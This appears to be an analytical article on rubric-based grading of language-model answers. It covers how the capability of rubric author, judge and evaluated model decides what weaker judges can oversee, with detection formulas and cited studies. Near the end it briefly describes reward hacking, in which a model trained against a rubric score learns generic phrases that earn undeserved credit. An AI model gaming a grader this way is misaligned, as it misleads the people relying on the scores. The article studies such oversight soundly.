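# Rubric author, judge and evaluated model: how their relative capability decides what rubric grading can oversee

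## Who are the three parties in rubric grading, and how can they be ranked?

Rubric grading is used to assess open-ended answers, such as a treatment recommendation or a legal memo, that cannot be graded with a simple answer key. One party writes a list of criteria for the task, another checks an answer against each criterion, and a formula turns the verdicts into a score. The method comes from education. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing outputs. Developers use these rubrics to compare finished models and to supply the reward for training a model.

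The author (A) writes the rubric, the judge (J) decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the evaluated model (M) produces the answers. A may be a human expert, a language model, or the two working together. J is usually a model, and often a cheap one, because it runs on every answer while A writes each rubric once. *AutoChecklist* (2026), a software toolkit, keeps the checklist writer and the scorer as separate parts that a user can swap. The choice of judge affects the score. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following, three judges graded identical answers from 14 models, and the average pass rate ranged from 61.2% under GPT-5.5 to 68.1% under Claude Opus 4.6.

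Oversight is the effort to detect serious flaws in what a model produces. If A can write down what a good answer needs, a weak J might catch flaws that it would never notice on its own, perhaps even in the work of a much more capable model. How well this works depends on how A, J and the evaluated model rank in capability.

### One question and its rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete item from its medical training data. The patient is a 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg with severe metabolic acidosis, meaning his blood is far too acidic (pH 7.05, base deficit −40 mEq/L). The question is how much sodium bicarbonate he should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates 780 mEq (40 × 65 × 0.3) but recommends only about 150 mEq, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. The rubric has seven weighted criteria.

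Suppose M applies the formula correctly, shows its arithmetic, quotes the patient's figures, and then recommends all 780 mEq within four hours, with no word of caution. A judge might mark it like this:

| Criterion (shortened) | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula: base deficit × weight × 0.3 | 5 | met | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over the first 4 hours | 5 | not met | 0 |
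| Explains that a partial correction comes first, to avoid overcorrection | 4 | not met | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, before noting the adjusted dose | 3 | met, read generously | 3 |
| Reads the base deficit as severe acidosis that calls for caution | 2 | not met | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight, pH, PCO2 and bicarbonate accurately | 3 | met | 3 |
| Pitfall: does not mention the risks of rapid overcorrection | −1 | met, so the fault is present | −1 |

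The score is the sum of weight times verdict, divided by the sum of the weights:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $v_k$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The answer above earns 10 points out of 21, or 0.48.

The negative weight lets a perfect answer score above 1. Such an answer earns 22 points, but the −1 lowers the denominator to 21, so the score is 1.05. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system in which a model writes and refines rubrics, avoids this by dividing by the positive weights only, which would give the imagined answer 0.45. For training, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the printed numbers with a weight for each criterion based on its category (1.0 for essential, 0.7 for important, 0.3 for optional, 0.9 for pitfalls) and reworded the pitfalls as faults that the answer avoids. The same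 answer then earns 2.4 out of 5.3, again about 0.45.

So an answer that would give the patient five times the recommended dose gets nearly half marks. J made no gross mistake. A decided that the dose should count for 5 points and the arithmetic for another 8, and A could have chosen a harsher rule. Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, pass an answer only if it meets every check, and under that rule the 780 mEq answer fails. J has some discretion in the fourth row, because the criterion requires the arithmetic "before noting the adjusted dose" and this answer never adjusts the dose. A strict judge would refuse the 3 points, and the score would drop to 0.33.

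The figure of 150 mEq appears in the reference answer, which GPT-4o had when it wrote the rubric. The figure can't be derived from the question, so an author without the reference answer would have needed the clinical knowledge to supply it.

### Judging with no criteria, or with all of them at once

In rubric-free judging, J grades without the list. In Gunjal and colleagues' baseline version, J is given the question and the answer and rates the overall quality from 1 to 10. J then has to supply the standard. If J lacks the knowledge that 780 mEq in four hours is dangerous, it may well give the answer an 8 for its tidy arithmetic.

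A third arrangement falls between this and the item-by-item method. J reads the whole rubric but returns a single rating from 1 to 10, which Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation. A still supplies the criteria, but J now weighs them. A sensible J could give the 780 mEq answer a low rating for its dose alone, regardless of the rubric's weights, while a less sensible J could excuse the dose because everything else looks right. By contrast, the judge in *KWBench* (2026), a test of knowledge work, sees one answer and one criterion and returns pass or fail. It never sees the other criteria, so it cannot trade one off against another.

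The format of a rubric can greatly change how many answers pass. Asgari and colleagues took answers that human annotators had marked as faithful to their source texts and graded them against ten generic checks written by Claude Opus 5.5. When the judge gave a separate yes or no for each check and an answer had to pass all ten, 41% passed. When the judge read the same checks as one paragraph and gave one verdict, 75% passed. On their other main task, reports on the security of an invented cloud system, the same change of format moved the pass rate by only a few points, and the content of the checks mattered far more.

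### Four skills that one word hides

Whether one model is more capable than another depends on the task and, in rubric grading, on the role. Answering the bicarbonate question requires knowing the formula and knowing that the full amount should not be given at once. Recognising a good answer can be easier. A trainee who could derive neither figure might still sense, with both answers side by side, that 780 is reckless. Stating what makes an answer good requires writing all seven lines of the rubric, including those for mistakes that M has not yet made. Checking one stated criterion may require only finding "150 mEq" in a paragraph. Gunjal and colleagues instruct their author model to aim for criteria this simple, which a non-expert can apply without inferring anything or looking anything up.

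Researchers can measure these skills separately. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) records, for each question, whether a model answers correctly and whether it correctly classifies another model's answer, then examines how closely the two are related. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) also examines the link between generating and evaluating. *RubricEval* (2026) tests how well models check single criteria. On its easier set, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, reaches about 65% balanced accuracy, where guessing would give 50%, while stronger judges reach about 90%. Other studies test whether a model that recognises quality can also state what makes an answer good.

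*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) separates answering from checking most clearly. Two cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and then graded all the answers. More effort in answering raised Luna's marks from 0.790 to 0.934 of full credit but did not change Sonnet's. More effort in grading changed the marks that either model gave by at most 0.006.

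For twelve of the questions, Lin then removed the detailed criteria but kept the official answer, and the judges agreed as well as before. When Lin removed the official answer too, agreement fell from 0.888 to 0.628 on a scale where 1 means that it makes no difference who grades, marks rose by 0.074, and effort began to matter again. It seems that J can check answers easily because the text it holds supplies the hard knowledge. Without that text, J has to answer the question itself. I would not extend the result far beyond school examinations, because no human marker scored these answers and the judges could earn high marks on most of the questions themselves.

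Much weaker judges have also done well. In *RocketEval*, Wei et al. (2025) used Gemma-2-2B, a very small model, to grade checklists. They report a correlation of 0.965 with human preferences, comparable to GPT-4o, but they also reweighted the checklist items to fit supervised annotations, so the result is not due to the judge alone.

### Thirteen orderings, and the five with a stronger author

The letters a, j and m stand for the capabilities of the rubric author, judge and evaluated model on one kind of task. The natural way to rank them is by how well each would do the task itself, since all three could at least attempt it. The author's skill at stating criteria and the judge's skill at checking answers need to be assessed separately, because a party can rank high on the task and still be poor in its role.

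If one allows ties, three parties can stand in 13 orders. In five of them the judge is stronger than the author: j > a > m, j > m > a, m > j > a, j > a = m and j = m > a. These make little sense as a design, since J could write a better rubric than the one it receives. In three the two are equal: a = j > m, m > a = j and a = j = m. This is what happens when one model writes the rubric and then applies it. The remaining five put the author strictly above the judge:

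- **a > j > m.** GPT-4o writes the medical rubrics, GPT-4o-mini judges, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B learns from the scores. This is the arrangement of Gunjal and colleagues.
- **a > j = m.** GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, prepares the rubrics from the examination papers, and GPT-5.6 Luna both sits the examination and marks it, as in Lin's experiment.
- **a > m > j.** An invented case: a company's largest model writes the rubric, its middle model answers, and its smallest ticks the boxes.
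- **a = m > j.** While it builds a rubric, Rubricon has GPT-5.1 write the criteria and also some of the sample answers, and the smaller GPT-5 mini scores those answers.
- **m > a > j.** Tkachenko and colleagues later use the finished rubrics on answers from newer models, GPT-5.2 Thinking among them, with GPT-5.1 still the author and GPT-5 mini still the judge.

The last two examples come from one system, so the ordering depends on the particular grading run rather than the method, and it can also change from item to item. A reference answer helps the model writing the rubric do better on that item than it could unaided, as it did for GPT-4o with the 150 mEq. In Lin's case, Sol mostly extracted standards that examination boards had already published, so the boards could fairly be considered the real author.

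### Two comparisons

A high score for rubric grading means little unless we know what would have happened without the rubric. There are two ways to do without one.

To measure how much oversight a rubric adds, one can have the same judge grade the same answers with and without it, and count the flaws the judge catches only with the rubric. *RubricBench* (2026) compares the same judge with no rubric, with a rubric of its own, and with one written by humans, keeping the prompts and settings fixed. The difference can be large. In a test by Asgari and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged security reports without criteria and passed every report that left out a real security problem. With six hand-written checks, it caught every flawed report. The gain is real, but the person who wrote the checks had also planted the flaws and so knew what to check for.

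In the other comparison, the author grades the answers itself. Suppose J alone catches 30 of 100 serious flaws, J with the rubric catches 70, and A also catches 70 by reading the answers. The rubric helps J catch 40 more flaws, but J still catches no more than A does alone. The rubric saves A a lot of reading, which may be worthwhile, but anyone who relies on the verdict is relying on A's judgment.

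In this comparison A, the rubric author, must read answers without its rubric, because it may notice a fault that it never thought to write down. Lin's frontier judges, including Sol, gave nearly the same marks as the cheap ones, but they graded with the rubric. This shows that a stronger reader applies the rubric no differently, but not what that reader would have caught without it.

The author can also do worse than its rubric. Grading without a rubric, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 75% of the security reports that left out a problem. When Sonnet applied checklists that Opus 5.5 had written for these reports, it failed every flawed report, but it also failed about 96% of the correct ones, mostly for lacking things the task had never asked for, such as advice on repairs. A rubric that fails nearly everything will catch nearly every flaw, so both comparisons have to count the good answers failed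 as well as the bad ones caught.

### Where a human author stands

Human experts are hard to place in this ranking. Many may already be worse at answering than the models they grade. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics by physicians, do not score highly under HealthBench's own rubrics, and they stopped treating those answers as a gold standard. Yet a physician who writes a hurried answer may still know what a careful one should contain. Physicians can therefore rank below M at writing answers but above it at stating what a good answer needs, and a single value a cannot represent both abilities.

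Experts also don't all rank at the same point on the scale. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, two groups of physicians made 82,500 decisions about whether answers met criteria, and their agreement was substantial but uneven. The benchmark's automated judge agreed with one group at 0.844 and with the other at 0.808, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, so how good the judge appears depends partly on which physicians it is compared with.

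People also have some authority that has little to do with their capability. The annotators in Asgari and colleagues' data accepted answers that drew modest inferences from their sources, while Opus's checks did not allow such inferences. The annotators' view counted as correct because the grading was meant to serve human readers. A patient's wishes about treatment have the same standing, even if the model knows far more medicine. On matters of fact, however, a human author can be wrong and M can be right. Many rubrics include both kinds of criterion, so the same person may deserve deference on some criteria and need correction on others.

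## How do the author's mistakes and the judge's mistakes combine?

An author can leave out a criterion that matters, and a judge can misapply one that is in the rubric. In the bicarbonate example, if the rubric had no line about the dose, J would have to notice on its own that 780 mEq in four hours is dangerous. Even with that line, J could still wrongly credit an answer that mentions 150 mEq in passing and then recommends the full 780 mEq. A little arithmetic on these mistakes is enough to estimate when a rubric makes a judge better or worse.

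### The detection formula

Take a large set of answers with one serious flaw in each. Four quantities, all between 0 and 1, describe how J does on them:

- c is coverage, the share of the flaws for which the rubric has a criterion that would expose them.
- s is the chance that J detects a flaw that a criterion names.
- u is the chance that J, while using the rubric, detects a flaw that no criterion names.
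- d is the chance that J detects a flaw when it has no rubric.

J catches the covered flaws at rate s and the rest at rate u, so its detection rate with the rubric is

$$D = c\,s + (1-c)\,u$$

The rubric adds oversight only if D is greater than d. Subtracting u from both sides gives c(s − u) > d − u, and so, as long as s is greater than u,

$$c > \frac{d-u}{s-u}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that d = 0.40, s = 0.85 and u = 0.30. A rubric with coverage of 0.70 gives 0.70 × 0.85 + 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.685, so J catches 28.5 more flaws per hundred than it would without a rubric. Coverage of 0.25 gives 0.4375, only slightly better than the 0.40 without a rubric. The break-even coverage is 0.10 / 0.55, or about 0.18, and below that J catches fewer flaws with the rubric than without it. *PReMISE* (2026), a method for testing rubrics, compares judging with and without a rubric by how well the judge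 predicts human preferences.

Suppose A would catch 80% of the flaws by reading the answers itself. Even with the better rubric, J would catch 11.5 percentage points fewer. The rubric's coverage would have to reach about 0.91 for J to match A. With higher coverage, J would catch more flaws than A, which could happen if A knows what to look for but reads carelessly.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) gives an informal argument for why s would be higher than d when the judge compares two answers. If the judge gives one overall verdict on K equally weighted criteria, the difference between the answers on any one criterion is combined with the differences on the others, which may cancel it. The information the verdict gives about that criterion is proportional to 1/K², so with ten criteria it is a hundredth of what a direct comparison on that criterion would give. The argument is weaker for a flaw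 so serious that a sensible judge would give it most of the weight in an overall verdict.

The value of u can fall below d because people, at least, are less vigilant when a tool is also checking for problems. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) discusses operators who miss a danger because the computer raised no alarm. For a model judge, the grading format matters more. If J sees one criterion at a time and returns only pass or fail, a flaw that no criterion names can't affect the score except by accident, so u is close to 0. With the other numbers unchanged, break-even coverage rises to 0.47, and coverage of 0.25 gives a detection rate of 0.21, about half of J's rate alone. Letting J read the whole rubric and give one rating keeps u higher, but J can then also excuse a criterion that the answer failed.

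Breast screening provides a human example. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 sets of X-rays, 31 of them from women with cancer, with and without software that marks suspicious spots. The software marked 16 of the 31 cancers, so c was about 0.52. With the software, the radiologists' detection rate rose from 32.2% to 42.1%. If they did no worse than usual on the unmarked cancers (u = d), the formula gives an s of only about 0.51, meaning they dismissed nearly half of the correct marks. They may have done so because the software also marked 73 of the 89 cancer-free cases.

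### Whose capability sets each number

J's capability affects s the most. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges with a panel of three frontier models on medical rubrics. GPT-5 wrongly credited a criterion in 4.4% of its verdicts, GPT-4o-mini in 10.3% and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a small open model, in 37.1%. These are shares of all verdicts, including those on criteria that the answer met, so they understate how often a judge misses a fault. If 40% of the criteria were unmet, s would be about 0.89 for GPT-5, 0.74 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.07 for the Qwen model. If 60% were unmet, it would be about 0.93, 0.83 and 0.38.

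A also has some influence on s through its wording. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by cause. In the largest group, 32.9%, the criterion required two things and the judge gave credit when only one was met. An author could prevent many of these errors by splitting the criterion. The value of s also varies with the kind of criterion. In *RubricEval*, GPT-4o judged criteria about form correctly only 67.0% of the time, and it did even worse on criteria about the order of items.

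J's knowledge of the task largely determines d. When Lin removed the official answers from examination questions, the judges still separated good answers from bad on two questions they could work out themselves. On questions that required the official answer, the spread of marks shrank to about a third of its original size. J's knowledge also limits u. Both d and u also depend on m, since a stronger model's remaining flaws are likely to be harder to notice.

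Coverage depends on how far a is above or below m, because A has to foresee the flaws that M will actually produce, and a better M no longer makes the easy ones. Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, took 105 medical questions with expert rubrics and had three models write their own rubrics. When GPT-5.6 Terra edited its answers to fail every model-written criterion, the answers lost 55–70% of the expert criteria they had previously met. When it edited them to pass every model-written criterion, only Opus 5's rubrics produced a clear gain, of 11% of the expert criteria previously missed. The generated rubrics detected damage to an answer much better than they detected the faults a capable model had left in. If this holds elsewhere, a coverage figure measured on deliberately spoiled answers will overstate c for real ones. Chen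 and colleagues similarly expect, on theoretical grounds, that rubric scores become less informative as answers approach the best that the criteria can distinguish.

### Criteria that fail good answers

The detection formula counts only flawed answers, but A can also write an invalid criterion, one that a good answer has no reason to meet. *RubricBench* includes a request for a converter program that could not be built as specified. The right response was to explain this, as the human rubric required. The model-written rubric required particular software libraries, so it penalised the correct refusal for its missing code and rewarded a program falsely described as handling every case.

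Let q be the share of good answers that fall foul of an invalid criterion, and e the chance that J wrongly fails a good answer for some other reason. If J applies invalid criteria as faithfully as valid ones, the share of good answers it fails is

$$f = q\,s + (1-q)\,e$$

Suppose q = 0.20 and e = 0.05, again invented. Then f = 0.21. Suppose also that J fails 10% of good answers when it has no rubric, and that A, reading for itself, fails 5%:

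| Arrangement | Flawed answers caught | Good answers failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| J with no rubric | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| J with a rubric, coverage 0.70 | 0.685 | 0.21 | 0.475 |
| J with a rubric, coverage 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.21 | 0.2275 |
| A reading the answers itself | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

The last column is Youden's index, a standard measure for medical tests: 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that fails good and bad answers equally often. The rubric with coverage of 0.25, which looked slightly useful before, is now worse than no rubric. Writing f₀ for the share of good answers that J fails without a rubric, the break-even condition becomes

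$$c > \frac{(d-u)+(f-f_0)}{s-u}$$

which is about 0.38 with these numbers instead of 0.18.

Youden's index gives the two error rates equal weight, which users may not want. In a batch of 100 flawed answers and 900 good ones, the rubric with coverage of 0.70 catches 28.5 more flawed answers but wrongly fails 99 more good ones, or about 3.5 good answers for each extra flawed one caught. That ratio could be acceptable for checking drug doses but too high for cover letters.

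A better judge makes this problem worse. If s increases from 0.85 to 0.95, J catches more flaws but also enforces the bad criteria more strictly, so f rises to 0.23. The number q depends mainly on A's knowledge of the task, and probably also on m, because a stronger model may find a correct approach that A never considered. The scoring rule matters too. If an answer must pass every check, ten checks that each wrongly fail a random 5% of good answers would together fail 40% of them. In a weighted sum, each mistake would only deduct some points.

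### Telling the faults apart

A wrong score doesn't show whether the rubric's author or the judge caused it. *SoK* (2026), a review of work on grading legal answers, describes a Polish study of an examination for a public-procurement appeals board. A model judge, given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, awarded between 85 and 90 points out of 100 to three model-written judgments. The committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors. Perhaps no criterion named those errors, or the judge missed them, or the points for everything else outweighed them. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) points out more generally that researchers often assess a rubric by how well judges agree or how much a trained model improves, and that both measures depend on the judge as well as the rubric.

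Changing one party at a time separates the author's mistakes from the judge's. Mahmoud and colleagues kept the rubric and replaced the judge with their panel, so any change in the verdicts came from judge error. They then compared the panel's verdicts with those of strong judges that had no rubric, which points to faults in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automated grading, stresses that a better judge fixes only the judge's mistakes.

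It is less clear how much the judge matters when the rubric is held constant. In Lin's experiment, the choice of judge explained 0.2% of the variation in marks, and the answer being marked explained 95.6%. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model under five judges with identical rubrics. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The judge may have mattered less in Lin's experiment because the judges mostly had official answers to check against. Liu and colleagues' judges read the whole rubric and gave a single rating, which leaves more to the judge, and training may have magnified small differences between them.

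### What the assumptions hide

The formula assumes that the author's and judge's errors are independent, meaning that the flaws A leaves out are, on average, as easy for J to notice unaided as the flaws A names. That is doubtful if A and J are similar models, because A may write criteria for the same flaws that J would notice without them.

The effect can reverse the result. Suppose that 40 of every 100 flaws are obvious and 60 are subtle, and that without a rubric J catches 85% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones, again 40 in total. The rubric raises J's detection rate to 85% for the flaws it names and lowers both original rates by a quarter for the rest. If the rubric names 25 flaws, 10 obvious and 15 subtle, J catches about 44, as the formula predicts. If all 25 are obvious, J catches only about 35, fewer than with no rubric. If all 25 are subtle, J catches about 49. Coverage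 therefore helps more when it includes flaws that J would usually miss without a rubric.

Real tools often help less where help is needed more. The screening software marked 10 of the 11 cancers classed as false negatives but only 5 of the 20 with minimal signs. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2002), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built their model of computer-assisted X-ray reading around this correlation between human and machine failures. Their model improves on the formula here in that respect.

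Adding more judges has limited benefit because judges also share mistakes with each other. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), all five judges picked the same wrong top rating in five of the cases where one judge was confidently wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine frontier judges were worth about two independent votes.

The formula also assumes one flaw per answer. If J fails any answer in which it finds a flaw, two independent flaws would raise the detection rate from 0.685 to 0.90 with the rubric and from 0.40 to 0.64 without it, so a single-flaw test understates how many bad answers J rejects. But the number of rejected answers can overstate how well J catches dangerous flaws, since J may fail an answer for a trivial flaw and miss a dangerous one.

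Finally, the formula assumes that nobody is training M against the score. It treats s as fixed, but a model trained this way can learn which phrases earn undeserved credit. *MetaRubric* (2026) calls one version of this "Vacuous Credit", where the judge accepts a generic statement in place of the specific information the criterion requires.

### Two published models of rubric noise

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, model a judge that compares two answers by adding up weighted verdicts on many criteria. Each criterion k has an edge μₖ, which measures how far its verdict leans towards the better answer, plus some noise. They assume that every edge is positive and that no two criteria have perfectly correlated noise. The chance of preferring the worse answer is then at most

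$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

where w holds the weights, μ the edges and Σ the variances and correlations of the noise. For n equally weighted criteria with the same edge μ, noise of variance 1 and correlation ρ between each pair, the fraction becomes nμ² / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). Take an edge of 0.3, which means that a criterion points to the better answer 65% of the time. With independent noise, 40 criteria bring the bound down to 0.17. With a correlation of 0.2 the bound is 0.82, and it never falls below 0.80 however many criteria A writes.

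This bound handles correlation, weights and rubrics of any length, which the detection formula does not. But a single edge combines whether the criterion is valid with whether J applies it properly, so the bound doesn't show whose mistake to fix. It also has no term for how J would do without the rubric, so it gives no break-even point at which the rubric starts to help. Its assumption of positive edges rules out invalid criteria, although the experiments suggest that they are common. When GPT-4o judged pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, it was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% with rubrics it wrote from the question alone. The second figure is below chance, though tied scores may explain part of the shortfall. Shen and colleagues raised accuracy to 73.3% by splitting broad criteria, discarding misleading or redundant ones and adjusting the weights for correlation.

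*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) uses a model from educational testing. Each criterion has a difficulty and a discrimination, and the chance of passing it rises with the quality of the answer, fastest when that quality is near the criterion's difficulty. A criterion that nearly every answer passes, or nearly every answer fails, reveals very little about quality. This model is more realistic than a single s for all criteria, and it explains how a rubric can lose its value as M improves. But it estimates quality from the verdicts alone, so a flaw that no criterion names doesn't affect the estimate. It also assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known.

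### Why delegate to a weaker judge?

If A would catch 80% of the flaws by reading and J with A's rubric catches 68.5%, A should do the grading unless delegation has another benefit, the most obvious being that it can save computation. Suppose A needs 50 units of computation to write a rubric and 10 to read an answer, while J needs 1 to grade an answer. Delegation then uses less computation from the sixth answer on, and for 1,000 answers it uses 1,050 units instead of 10,000. If 100 of those answers are flawed, J would miss about a dozen more of them than A would. A could use some of the saved computation to reread the answers that J only just passed.

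Writing the criteria before seeing any answer also holds every answer to the same standard. A grader who reads the answers first can adopt a standard that suits a fluent one. However, criteria written without seeing any answers cover less. Shen and colleagues found that accuracy on JudgeBench was 66.8% when GPT-4o could look at eight sample answers before writing its rubrics, and 42.9% when it could not. A sensible compromise is to write the rubric with some sample answers at hand, then fix it before seeing the answers to be graded.

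A rubric is also a standard that people can read and dispute. A physician could read the seven bicarbonate criteria in a minute and object, before J grades any answers, that the arithmetic is worth more than the dose. An unexplained verdict from A gives the physician nothing comparable to dispute. The law can require reasons, and *SoK* points out that a bare preference between two scripts conflicts with an examiner's duty to give them. But anyone who wants a high score can read the rubric too, so *PReMISE* also tests each rubric against an attacker that sees its text and targets it.

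## What does a rubric add when its author is stronger than the evaluated model?

If A does a task better than M, A can usually find M's mistakes by reading the answers. Writing a rubric lets A hand that reading to a cheaper judge, J, and how well this works depends on how much of A's knowledge J can use. J may be stronger than M, equally strong, or weaker. The case with a stronger judge has the most evidence and is also the easiest, because such a judge would catch many of M's mistakes without a rubric.

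### A judge that also outranks the evaluated model

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o's rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 with the whole rubric in view, and training made the better-rated answers more likely. They repeated this with other judges, and then with each judge rating without the rubric. The percentages are the trained models' scores:

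| Judge during training | With the rubric | Without it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | 2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | 0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | 4.7 |

The rubric never lowered the score, but the gain was not consistently related to the judge's strength. If the rubric mainly supplied knowledge that the judge lacked, it should have helped the 14B judge more than the 32B judge, but it helped less. Gunjal and colleagues stress that the scores lie closer together with rubrics than without. They span 2.9 points with rubrics and 3.4 without. If the 7B judge is excluded, they span 2.9 points with rubrics and 0.5 without, so the finding depends on a single training run, the one that used the 7B judge and no rubric.

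The table gives no error ranges, but elsewhere in the paper, what looks like the same setup scores 35.9% in one experiment and 37.2% in another. That 1.3-point difference gives some idea of the noise, and the gains for the 14B and 32B judges are too small to interpret in comparison.

Gunjal and colleagues also tested judges directly, on about 3,000 pairs of medical answers. In each pair, a clinician had approved one answer, and the other was a copy that OpenAI's o3 had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with a rubric, and the smallest gained most. This test measures added oversight better than a training score does, because the judge and the answers stay fixed. But it probably overstates how much the rubrics help, because planted faults are easier to foresee than the ones a capable model makes on its own. Also, if A wrote its criteria from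 the same approved answer, the rubric already described one of the two texts. Consistent with this, rubrics written without a reference answer helped less.

The content of a rubric mattered more than its form. Gunjal and colleagues found that a model trained with the same four general criteria for every question did worse than one trained with rubrics written for each question. One of the four criteria required the answer to be factually correct, which the judge can check only if it already knows what is correct.

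Rubrics tuned with one judge can also help other judges. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a bank of rubrics tuned with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, then given unchanged to four other judges, from GPT-OSS-20B to Qwen3.5-397B. On *RubricBench*, the five judges averaged 80.6% accuracy with the bank and 57.4% with no rubric. Rubrics the judges wrote themselves did not raise accuracy (57.3%).

The choice of judge still affects the outcome when the judge is much stronger than the evaluated model and the rubric is fixed. Training with each of the five judges that Liu and colleagues compared also led to different scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of hard science questions, ranging from 0.345 to 0.406. On HealthBench, training on the average rating of two judges gave 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training on each separately. Leaving out the roughly 5% of answers on which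 the two disagreed most raised the score to 0.347. Even with an explicit rubric, a small share of answers stayed open to interpretation, and the grades on those answers seem to have held the model back. The study has no run without a rubric, so it can't show what the rubric added.

### A judge level with the evaluated model, or below it

In Gunjal and colleagues' table, the judge that gained most from a rubric was Qwen-7B-Instruct, which is the same size and family as the model in training (M). Training with this judge and GPT-4o's rubric produced a better model than training with any of the larger judges without a rubric, though it beat the best of them by only 1.3 points. No judge in that experiment started out weaker than M, but a judge that starts level can fall behind as training improves M, which makes the judge's mistakes more dangerous.

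Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested judges weaker and stronger than the evaluated model, Qwen3-4B. They used 1,500 science questions with rubrics that o3-mini had written for Gunjal and colleagues. The judges graded two answers to each question, the dataset's reference answer and one by Qwen3-4B, and their verdicts on individual criteria were compared with GPT-4o's. The study obtained verdicts in three ways: asking the judge for one in words, comparing the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No", and using a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the verdict from the judge's internal activations.

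| Judge | Rank against Qwen3-4B | Verdict in words | Yes/No probabilities | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | below | 0.413 | 0.433 | 0.793 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | below | 0.443 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Qwen3-4B | level | 0.496 | 0.738 | 0.851 |
| Qwen3-8B | above | 0.609 | 0.756 | 0.864 |

The measure is macro-F1, which averages a judge's F1 score on met criteria with its F1 score on unmet ones. A judge that always returns the same verdict can score at most 0.5, so the three smaller judges, when asked for written verdicts, did no better than a judge that never read the answer. Their scores were low partly because Xie and colleagues counted unreadable replies as wrong. Qwen3-4B's score rose to 0.738 when they compared the probabilities of the verdicts instead. On simpler rubrics of six criteria each, its written verdicts were 0.790 accurate, compared with 0.370 for the 0.6B model.

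The probe column suggests that even a 1.7B model encodes whether an answer meets a criterion, though its verdicts are unreliable when it is prompted for them. In a training run, the 1.7B probe raised a model's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With the prompted 8B judge, the score reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. But Xie and colleagues trained the probe on GPT-4o's verdicts and tested it against more of them, so some of the small model's apparent judgment may be GPT-4o's.

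Lin's examination experiment covers a much narrower capability gap. Every model graded all the answers, so some judges graded answers that were better than their own. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort wrote the weakest answers, yet its marks differed little from those of the other judges. Expensive judges also did not agree better with one another. Agreement was 0.813 between the most expensive pair, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 at high effort, and 0.913 between the two cheapest judges.

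Lin acknowledges that the cheap judges are small only compared with their frontier counterparts, and that the experiment doesn't establish how weak a judge can be. On Xie and colleagues' science rubrics, a judge that answers in words fails somewhere between 4B and 8B parameters. Lin also had no human markers, and agreement among judges is a poor substitute for them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports that judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels on every set of ordinal ratings it examined. Lin's main safeguard was to have the judges grade the official answers, which scored 0.990, and some blank sheets, which scored exactly 0. These scores show that the judges could tell a perfect answer from an empty one, but not that they graded the answers in between correctly.

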